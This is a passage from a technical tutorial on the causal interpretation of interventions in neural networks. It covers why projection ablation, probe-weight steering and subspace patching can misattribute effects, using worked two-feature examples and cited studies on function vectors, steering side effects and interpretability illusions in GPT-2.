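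Verdini and colleagues attribute the difference to the way these models continue from their own earlier output. If, to simplify, each new piece of speech starts with the speed value of the piece before it, adding −1 at every step gives −1, −2, −3 and so on, while clamping to −1 gives −1 every time. On one very long sentence, Qwen3-TTS kept accelerating when they added the "fast" vector, but reached a steady speed within a few words when they clamped. The failure of I2 matters in practice here because the usual causes of the speed value include the model's earlier speech, which the edit has already changed.

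But meeting I2 does not guarantee better speech. For a moderate speed-up of 25% in CosyVoice2, clamping produced a word error rate of 17.6%, while adding produced 4.1% but fell somewhat short of the target speed. For moderate changes to the other two models, both rules usually worked well.

### Why removing a projection does not set the feature to zero

Clamping to zero, also known as directional ablation, is a common way to remove a feature. It sets the component along v to zero, but this sets the feature to zero only if the component and the feature are the same thing, which they aren't when features overlap.

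In the two-feature example, u lies along e_u = (1, 0) and t along e_t = (0.6, 0.8), so r = (u + 0.6t, 0.8t). The component of r along e_u is its first number, u + 0.6t. Removing it leaves

$$r := (0,\ 0.8t).$$

The reading directions f_u = (1, −0.75) and f_t = (0, 1.25) then give the new values of the features:

$$f_u \cdot r = -0.75 \times 0.8t = -0.6t, \qquad f_t \cdot r = 1.25 \times 0.8t = t.$$

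So t is unchanged, but u is −0.6t instead of 0, and the outcome is

$$Y = 2(-0.6t) + 3t = 1.8t.$$

If u were really 0, r would be (0.6t, 0.8t) and Y would be 3t. On four prompts, the two edits compare as follows:

| Original u | t | u after projection | Y after projection | Y with u set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | −2.4 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

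The first two rows have the same result, so the original value of u no longer matters, which is an improvement over steering. But I2 also requires that u depend only on the edit, and u now depends on t, which had no influence on it before. The first number in r includes 0.6t contributed by t, and the projection removes this along with u, so it subtracts 0.6t too much. If the two directions have length 1 and their dot product is ρ, projecting out u's direction leaves u at −ρt. The error disappears only if the directions are perpendicular or t is 0.

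A researcher who uses the edited model to measure the effect of t will get 1.8 per unit instead of 3. The obvious check, measuring the component along e_u, won't reveal the mistake because that component is zero on every prompt after the edit. A researcher who treats that component as the feature will conclude that the edit removed the feature. The average of u may also be zero if t is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

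The correct edit reads the feature along one direction and writes along another:

$$r := r + (k - f_u \cdot r)\,e_u.$$

With k = 0 on the first prompt, the edit reads u = 1 and subtracts e_u from (2.2, 1.6). The result is (1.2, 1.6), where u is 0, t is 2 and Y is 6. This is an interventional of the kind that Geiger and colleagues propose. Projecting out f_u would also set u to 0 but would change t.

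The same point applies to clamping at any other value. The slow and fast recordings in the speech experiments differ only in tempo, so comparing them is a good way to find a direction for writing the speed. But Verdini and colleagues also read the speed along that direction. If another feature overlaps with it, the clamp will set the speed to a value that depends on that feature.

### Function vectors

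Researchers sometimes describe steering as putting the model into the state it would normally have for some task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* for function vectors, a kind of steering vector that is supposed to represent a task such as translation into Spanish.

A function vector comes from prompts that contain ten examples of a task, followed by a query. For translation, a correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly. Shih and colleagues found the attention heads whose outputs, when copied into shuffled prompts, did most to restore the right answer. They averaged these heads' outputs at the last token over 45 correct prompts, then added a large multiple of the result to the residual stream at the last token of new shuffled prompts.

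They chose one setting for each of two models because steering worked well there: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating from English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. On 64 new prompts per model, they compared steering with patches from the matching correct prompt. Y was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They scored each edit by its average effect on Y, as a share of the effect of patching the last token after every remaining layer:

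| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch after every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Patch after one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector at full strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction at full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural change" is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at the layer where Shih and colleagues steered. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors they added were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22). When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, almost all of the effect disappeared.

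Writing in the exact activation that the model has on a correct prompt did almost nothing at this layer and token, so steering there did not work by recreating that activation. In Llama, the right function vector worked and none of the alternatives did, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one. This may not be a general difference between the models, since they had different tasks, layers and steering strengths.

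The one-layer patch satisfies I2 because it is a hard intervention on the activation. Steering is a soft intervention and does not satisfy I2, yet only steering had a large effect. This is possible because I2 concerns how an edit controls X, not how far it moves X. A very large addition can also come close to satisfying I2 in practice. If u varies between 1 and 3 across prompts, adding 200 gives values between 201 and 203, so the prompt's remaining influence is relatively small. But the edit then tests values near 200, not the values the model normally uses.

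Shih and colleagues also added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a representation of the task that could persist by itself, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases they tried, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

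For contrast, Shih and colleagues also edited a value that a model demonstrably computes with. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit, without changing the written text, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

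A function vector for the first version of this task produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases, a seemingly similar result, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation space that held the bit. Later layers may still have converted the rest of the vector into a change in the bit. The right answer after steering is therefore not enough to establish which variable the edit set, or whether it set one.

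### When the same information comes back

The one-layer patch may have failed because the model could get the information elsewhere. The patch replaced the activation at the last token, but the earlier tokens still carried activations from the shuffled prompt, which later attention heads could read. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task at another position or layer, or across several.

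Whether this violates I2 depends on what X is. If X is the last token's activation after layer 7, I2 holds, because X has exactly the value that the researcher wrote. Activations in later layers are different variables and can still respond to the rest of the prompt. I2 fails if X is "the task that the model is doing", wherever the model represents it, because the patch changes only part of what determines X and the shuffled examples still influence the rest. With the first choice of X, the experiment is sound but shows only that this one activation has little effect while the others respond normally.

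Patching after every remaining layer prevents the last token from picking up the old information again, but it doesn't locate the task either. The model computes its next-token scores from the last layer's activation, so replacing only that activation would produce the correct prompt's scores for the first token of the answer, whatever the earlier layers contained.

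## Third clause: does the edit also change other features?

I3 requires that an edit affect the outcome Y only through the target variable X. Edits aimed at one feature often break this rule because the same activations usually encode several features. The whole-vector patch in the two-feature example broke it for this reason.

### Fat-handed edits

An edit is fat-handed if it changes causes of Y other than X by a route that does not pass through X, like a hand too thick to turn one dial without knocking the dials next to it. The term comes from the literature on causal inference, where Scheines used it in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005) for two faulty experiments. In the first, the intervention directly causes Y as well as X, which he calls fatal to causal inference. In the second, it causes X and another variable, Z, which causes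 Y. A researcher who measures Z can rescue the second experiment by checking whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same Z.

Eaton and Murphy, in *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, use "fat hand" more loosely, for an intervention that acts on many variables at once, whether or not the extra variables affect the outcome. They were interested in drugs and genetic mutations, where the experimenter often does not know what the intervention acts on. Their method adds the intervention to the causal graph and infers its direct targets from the data. On measurements of proteins under various treatments, this method fitted the data better than assuming that each treatment had acted perfectly on its intended target.

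Only the narrower sense describes a violation of I3. The clause also exempts variables between X and Y and, in Woodward's revised definition, the realizers of X.

### An edit can be clean for one outcome and not another

Gebharter and Schurz point out that I3 allows extra changes that do not affect Y through a path that bypasses X. Counting the features that an edit changes is therefore not enough to tell whether the edit is fat-handed.

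The whole-vector patch is fat-handed with respect to Y = 2u + 3t because it changes t as well as raising u from 1 to 2. Suppose the researcher also records the outcome V = 5u on the same run. V rises from 5 to 10, entirely because of u. The same patch is therefore an intervention on u with respect to V, but not with respect to Y.

Whether a patch to a language model is fat-handed can depend on which output the researcher measures. Suppose that a patch changes the subject of a sentence from singular to plural and also changes the tense from present to past, and the researcher wants to know the effect of number. If Y is the logit for "were" minus the logit for "was", the change of tense doesn't affect Y as long as it raises both logits by the same amount. If Y is the logit for "were" minus the logit for "is", the change of tense also affects Y, so the patch is fat-handed.

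Logit differences have this advantage in general, because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The probability of "were" lacks it, because the model computes each probability from the scores of all tokens, so an edit that raises the score of an unrelated word lowers the probability of "were". A rating of a whole answer depends on so many features that few edits will be clean with respect to it.

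### Why edits to transformers move several features

A vector of 768 numbers can represent at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may encode many more features than that. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes superposition, in which a model compresses many features into fewer dimensions. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, and overwriting it changes all of them.

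Overlapping directions cause the same trouble even when nobody edits a neuron. Suppose that a network fits three features into two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly:

$$e_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad e_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad e_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction, and they set negative results to zero. Adding e₁ lowers the readings of the other two features by 0.5 each. On a prompt where both are absent, their readings fall from 0 to −0.5, which is set back to 0, so the edit changes only its target. On a prompt where the second feature has the value 1, its reading falls to 0.5, so the same edit also changes that feature and is fat-handed.

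Whole-vector patches have a simpler problem in that they copy every difference between the source and the base. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing prompts that differ in only one property. If the source in the two-feature example had u = 2 and t = 2, the patch would write (3.2, 1.6) and raise Y from 8 to 10, as it should. This is hard to do with real sentences. Replacing "Germany" with "France" changes the capital, but also the language, the neighbouring countries and the first letter of the name.

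### Reading directions and writing directions

Researchers steer a feature by adding a vector to the activation, and they often take that vector from the weights of a linear probe trained to predict the feature from the activation. In the two-feature example, a probe trained to predict u from r would have the weights f_u = (1, −0.75), because no other weights give u exactly for every value of t.

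It is tempting to assume that the direction that best reveals u is also the best direction for changing it. But adding αf_u has these effects on the two features:

$$\Delta u = f_u \cdot \alpha f_u = \alpha(1 + 0.5625) = 1.5625\alpha,$$

$$\Delta t = f_t \cdot \alpha f_u = \alpha(1.25 \times -0.75) = -0.9375\alpha.$$

The edit raises u and lowers t, and the two changes nearly cancel in the outcome:

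$$\Delta Y = 2(1.5625\alpha) + 3(-0.9375\alpha) = 0.3125\alpha.$$

Adding αe_u instead raises u by α, leaves t alone and raises Y by 2α.

A researcher who steers with f_u and carefully measures the change in u will conclude that u raises Y by 0.3125/1.5625 = 0.2 per unit. This is a tenth of the true effect. If the coefficient of t were 4 instead of 3, Y would fall by 0.625α, so u would appear to lower Y.

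The mistake arises because f_u has to be insensitive to t. Its second entry, −0.75, cancels what t contributes to the first number in r. When the researcher adds f_u to the activation, that entry subtracts 0.75 from the number that encodes t.

If we know all the reading directions, we can calculate the writing directions from them. We put f_u and f_t in the columns of a matrix and invert it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

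The rows of the inverse are e_u and e_t. Calculating e_u this way requires both f_u and f_t, so a perfect probe for one feature is not enough to determine how to change that feature without changing others.

Scheines's remedy of comparing cases with the same Z, which here is t, does not work if the researcher only varies the strength of f_u on one prompt. Every strength moves u and t in the same proportion, so no two runs share a value of t and differ in u. A different edit breaks the deadlock. Adding f_t lowers u by 0.9375, raises t by 1.5625 and raises Y by 2.8125. If b_u and b_t are the effects of u and t per unit, the two edits give

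$$1.5625\,b_u - 0.9375\,b_t = 0.3125, \qquad -0.9375\,b_u + 1.5625\,b_t = 2.8125,$$

and the only solution is b_u = 2 and b_t = 3. Two fat-handed edits can therefore yield the right answer together, provided that the effects add up and the researcher can measure every relevant feature that the edits move.

There is some evidence from real models that a method that reads a feature well may not write it well. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) describe a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that predict a behaviour are not the ones that steer it. They tested several methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, using 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". For simple topics, the logit lens generally steered better than probes or steering vectors. It reads an activation using the matrix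 that turns the model's final activation into token scores, and writes using an approximate inverse of that matrix. For the probes, the researchers instead added the probe's own weights to the activation.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and steering vectors did worse because they had learned spurious correlations. Using one vector for both reading and writing could also have contributed. The comparison somewhat favors the logit lens, though, because it reads token scores, which helps when success means getting the model to mention a topic.

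### Contrast sets in which two properties vary together

The main alternative to probe weights is a difference of means. The researcher collects prompts with and without some property, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If t has the same average in both groups, its contributions cancel and the difference is a multiple of e_u. A difference of means is therefore the better choice for steering when the two groups are well matched.

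Suppose they are not. Let u be 1 for polite messages and 0 for rude ones, and let t be 1 for long messages and 0 for short ones. Three quarters of the polite messages in the contrast set are long, but only a quarter of the rude ones are. The groups then differ by 1 in their average u and by 0.5 in their average t, so the difference of means is

$$v = e_u + 0.5\,e_t = (1.3,\ 0.4).$$

The three candidate vectors compare as follows:

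| Vector added | Change in u | Change in t | Change in Y | Apparent effect of u, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, f_u | 1.5625 | −0.9375 | 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| Matched difference of means, e_u | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contaminated difference of means, v | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A bigger contrast set does not help if its messages have the same imbalance, because the average difference in length stays at 0.5. The researcher has to balance the groups, for example by discarding messages until long ones are equally common in both. The researcher may be able to construct the pairs instead, as Verdini and colleagues did when they changed only the tempo of their recordings.

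A researcher who already has an accurate probe for t can also repair the vector. Removing the part of v that lies along f_t gives

$$v - 0.32\,f_t = (1.3,\ 0.4) - (0,\ 0.4) = (1.3,\ 0),$$

which is a multiple of e_u. With more features, this correction keeps t fixed but may disturb others. And a researcher can balance or remove only the properties that someone has thought of.

### How often steering changes other behaviours

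Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, surveyed what steering changes besides its target. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and giving examples, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it. Between 47 and 52 of these vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

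They added each vector at a middle layer, at every token, while the model answered 96 prompts of six kinds. They used five strengths within a range that kept the text coherent, and sampled four answers to each prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model then scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is the change in B's score across the whole range of strengths.

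Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore seem to come from the particular directions used, not from any disturbance to the activations.

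A second language model ranked the answers very similarly to the first, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers on 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the preset standard on only four. The finding that steering changed the answers in many ways is therefore more reliable than the label of any one change.

Not every side effect violates I3. Minimal answers have less room for examples, so the drop in examples may result from the behaviour that the edit targeted, which I3 allows. If the vector separately suppresses examples, the edit is fat-handed with respect to any outcome that examples affect. The scores would look the same in both cases.

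Pairs of behaviours are more informative when steering towards either one changes the other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If thoroughness causes disclosure and not the reverse, an edit that directly changes only disclosure should not change thoroughness. So unless the two behaviours influence each other while the model writes its answer, at least one of the steering vectors must affect the other behaviour by a route that bypasses its own. The two effects had opposite signs, as here, in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions.

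Contaminated contrast sets could produce such a pattern. Perhaps the examples of thoroughness also tended to include disclosures of uncertainty, while the examples of disclosure tended to be brief. Ong and colleagues did not test this, but another of their results is consistent with it. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. In the models' ordinary answers, the largest shared pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0%. If the behaviours caused one another, we might expect ordinary answers to show the same trade-off more strongly. It seems more likely that many of the vectors share a component for elaboration. Length alone cannot fully explain the side effects, since it accounted for at most 19% of them.

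Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree. In the two-feature example, adding e_u leaves t unchanged, although the cosine similarity of e_u and e_t is 0.6, which suggests that t will rise. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot predict cases where A's effect on B and B's effect on A have opposite signs. In the three models, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

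Ong and colleagues did better by using a writing direction for the steered behaviour and a reading direction for the affected one. If v_A is the steering vector for A, r_B is a probe for B at a later layer, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the first layer appears at the later one, the predicted side effect is

$$r_B \cdot (W v_A).$$

In the two-feature example, with no layers in between, this becomes f_t · e_u = 0 for the clean vector and f_t · f_u = −0.9375 for the probe weights, which are the correct changes in t. Fitting W and the probes took fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size, which depended mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes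 in general.

The same distinction may explain an earlier finding that Ong and colleagues report, that making steering vectors perpendicular to one another does not stop them from interfering. In the two-feature example, it creates the interference. To make e_u perpendicular to e_t, we subtract the part that lies along e_t:

$$e_u - 0.6\,e_t = (0.64,\ -0.48) = 0.64\,f_u.$$

The result is a scaled-down copy of the probe weights. Adding it raises u by 1 and lowers t by 0.6. A vector leaves t unchanged only if it is perpendicular to f_t, the direction used to read t, and e_u already met that condition.

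Stronger steering tends to make side effects worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that scored steered text for fluency, for following instructions and for mentioning the intended concept. With every method they tested, each increase in strength made the model follow instructions less well. This matters for causal claims whenever Y depends on the model doing its task. For example, a model steered towards "honesty" may give fewer false answers because it answers the question less often.

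### What narrower edits gain and lose

A subspace patch copies only part of the source's activation, usually the part along one chosen direction, and leaves the rest of the base alone. In the two-feature example, the goal is to raise u from 1 to 2 while t stays at 2, using the source vector (2, 0), where u is 2 and t is 0. The result depends on the direction:

| Patch | r | u | t | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
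| Whole vector | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Part along e_u | (2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Part along f_u | (2.84, 1.12) | 2 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Read along f_u, write along e_u | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Before the patch, Y was 8. Patching along e_u leaves t unchanged but lowers u instead of raising it, because t contributes to the first number in the base but not in the source. Patching along f_u gives u the right value but also lowers t. Both come closer to the correct outcome of 10 than the whole-vector patch does, but only the patch that uses both directions reaches it.

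Researchers can find both directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that often has tens of thousands of entries. Its encoder reads the features and its decoder writes them, so a researcher can change one entry and leave the others unchanged.

However, the rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. If the researcher replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, the edit also changes everything the autoencoder failed to capture, which is another way of being fat-handed. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation avoids this, but large edits can still distort the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 test of autoencoder methods for erasing concepts, in which 44.7% to 100% of the edited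 activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder.

Researchers also have to work out what each dictionary entry represents. Bhalla and colleagues partly blame wrong labels for the poor results of autoencoders in their comparison. The survey describes later work by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), who chose entries using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions. Autoencoder steering then performed nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

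*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that editing units that respond to a single concept causes less collateral change. It also cites a finding that a unit's interpretability only weakly predicts its usefulness for steering. An edit to one such unit may leave other features unchanged but be too weak to change the behaviour, particularly if the network also encodes the concept elsewhere. The experiment would then correctly show that the unit has little effect, but not that the concept has little effect.

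Researchers can also narrow an edit by component. *Steer2Edit* (2026) argues that adding one vector to the whole residual stream can interfere with unrelated features. Its method finds the attention heads and MLP neurons that align most closely with a steering vector, then changes their weights to strengthen or weaken their contributions along that vector. This gave better trade-offs between the intended behaviour and general performance in tests of safety, truthfulness and efficient reasoning. But the method still relies on the original vector. If the contrast set mixed politeness with length, strengthening the components aligned with that vector will probably make answers longer as well as more polite.

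## Third clause: patches that use a normally inactive pathway

A patch along one direction can make a network give the answer a researcher predicted, even though the patched component plays no part in the normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. Whether such a patch breaks I3 depends on which variable we take as X.

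### A patch that flips the output

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that has one input x, three neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad Y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network copies x to Y through h₃. The neuron h₁ also tracks x, but it is disconnected because Y does not depend on it. The neuron h₂ is dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change Y.

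The formula for a subspace patch along a direction v of length 1 is

$$h := h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Suppose that x is −1 in the base and 1 in the source. The first two neurons are then (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source. We patch them along v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The component along v is 1/√2 in the source and −1/√2 in the base, a difference of √2.
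2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1).

Since h₃ is still −1, Y is now 2 − 1 = 1, which is the output for the source. Other patches between the same two runs give different results:

| What the patch copies | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
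| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h₃ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two runs differ in h₁ and agree in h₂, but v has components along both neurons, so patching along v turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. Copying both neurons leaves h₂ at 0, its value in both runs. A researcher who copies both neurons will conclude that they are irrelevant to the output, while one who patches along v may conclude that v carries x to the output.

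### Which clause fails?

Suppose X is h₁, the neuron that tracks the concept. The patch moves h₁ from −1 to 0, halfway between its base and source values. The new value still depends on the base, so I2 fails. I3 fails too, because the change in Y comes entirely through h₂, which is not on any path from h₁ to Y. Repeating the patch while holding h₂ at 0 confirms this, since Y stays at −1.

Now suppose that X is the component along v. Call it z, and call the perpendicular component w:

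$$z = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad Y = \sqrt{2}\,z + \sqrt{2}\,w + h_3.$$

The patch changes z from −0.71 to 0.71, so I1 holds. The new value comes from the source and no longer depends on the base, so I2 holds. w and h₃ keep their old values, so the patch reaches Y only through z, as I3 requires. The input stays the same, so I4 holds. The patch is therefore an intervention on z, and it correctly shows that z causes Y.

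On ordinary inputs, z is x/√2 and w is −x/√2, so their contributions to Y always cancel. The patch gives z its source value and leaves w at its base value, a combination that no input produces. If we copy w as well, Y goes back to −1. The patch's effect on Y therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses z to carry x to the output.

A researcher might also take X to be h₃, the variable that the network does use. The patch does not affect h₃, which still depends entirely on the base input, so I1 and I2 fail along with I3. The verdicts are then as follows:

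| X | Before | After | Clauses that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 | 0 | I2 and I3 |
| z | −0.71 | 0.71 | None |
| h₃ | −1 | −1 | I1, I2 and I3 |

The four clauses do not determine whether we should describe the network with h₁ and h₂ or with z and w. If we use h₁ and h₂, x affects Y by one route, but if we use z and w, it has two more routes, which cancel like the two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in this network, where rotating the coordinates puts the direction they call illusory in the place of h₃. They argue that it is not arbitrary in a transformer, where the rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with activations from other components.

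### Searching for a direction in GPT-2

Researchers often find directions to patch with distributed alignment search, which trains an alignment map so that swaps give the intended outputs. In its simplest form, the search adjusts a single direction by gradient descent and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Because the training objective depends only on the model's outputs, the search can return a direction like (1, 1)/√2.

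Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2. The name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 supply that information through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and earlier work had found that it contributes little.

The source and base sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch makes the model predict the wrong name. Without a patch, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by about 3.5 on average, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of this difference each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

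They also split each direction into two perpendicular parts. The MLP's output weights convert 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. One part lies within these dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they used the directions that have no effect on the three main name movers.

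| What the patch copies | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the ignored space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
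| Its part that name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results resemble those for the three-neuron network. The ignored part cannot affect the output by itself, but the patch loses more than two thirds of its effect without it. This part differs strongly between the two kinds of sentence, and the patch transfers that difference to the other part, which can change the output. The match is imperfect because the other part has a small effect when patched alone. By contrast, the effect of patching the direction in the residual stream barely depends on that direction's ignored part. The direction is also close to the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

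The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting to particular names can't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned in training.

They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. The MLP reads the residual stream, so some combination of its neurons will usually track whatever the components are communicating. Its output weights can usually write to any direction in the residual stream, so another combination could reproduce that signal. A search that combines the two will find a patch that works, whether or not the MLP normally contributes.

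### Patching and editing facts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues describe a second test, on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, covering 8 relations. For each pair, they searched an MLP layer for a direction that would make the model answer a question about the first fact with the answer to the second. For a pair such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the direction would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

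The patches often succeeded, but removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore eliminated their effect. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the ignored part and 0.4 with the rest, so most of the information that distinguished the subjects was in the ignored part.

This helps to explain why a method called ROME can change a fact a model has learned even when it edits a layer that does not seem to store that fact. ROME adds a simple matrix to the output weights of one MLP. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with edits to a single direction of the activations, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. They scored the edits on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer and 0 means no change. When they removed the ignored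 part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

Using a normally inactive pathway is acceptable if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the original fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and argue that such effects are ordinary consequences of how networks represent information. Inputs make activations vary along some directions, and other directions have no effect on later layers, but the two sets need not be perpendicular. A direction that captures a real representation will therefore usually have a component that has no effect on later layers, and removing that component may weaken the patch.

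Wu and colleagues show that even h₃ fails the test in the three-neuron network. The direction for h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, patching h₃ raises the output from 1 to 5. They calculate that patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of that change.

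This result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger.

But rescaling doesn't fix the test, because (1, 1)/√2 then passes too. This network has only one output, so only one direction of its activations affects Y, and removing the part of a patch direction that has no effect on Y always leaves that direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish h₃ from the supposed illusion. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations affect its output.

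Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search found anything in GPT-2's MLP. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets more than 90% right. They consider the logit difference misleading because a patch can remove much of it without changing any answer. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. In their replication, patches flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

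Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so three components that each removed half of the difference would together change the answer. The replication by Wu and colleagues gives this some support. They found no direction that flipped any answers when they searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, but a direction in the attention block's combined output flipped about 48%. A low flip rate for one component therefore doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

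More generally, the effects of separate patches need not sum to the effect of applying them together. If Y = ab, with a and b both 0 in the base and 1 in the source, patching either one alone leaves Y at 0, while patching both raises it to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine such hidden interactions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They treat activation patching as an estimate of each component's natural indirect effect, which is the change in the output when only that component takes its value from the other input.

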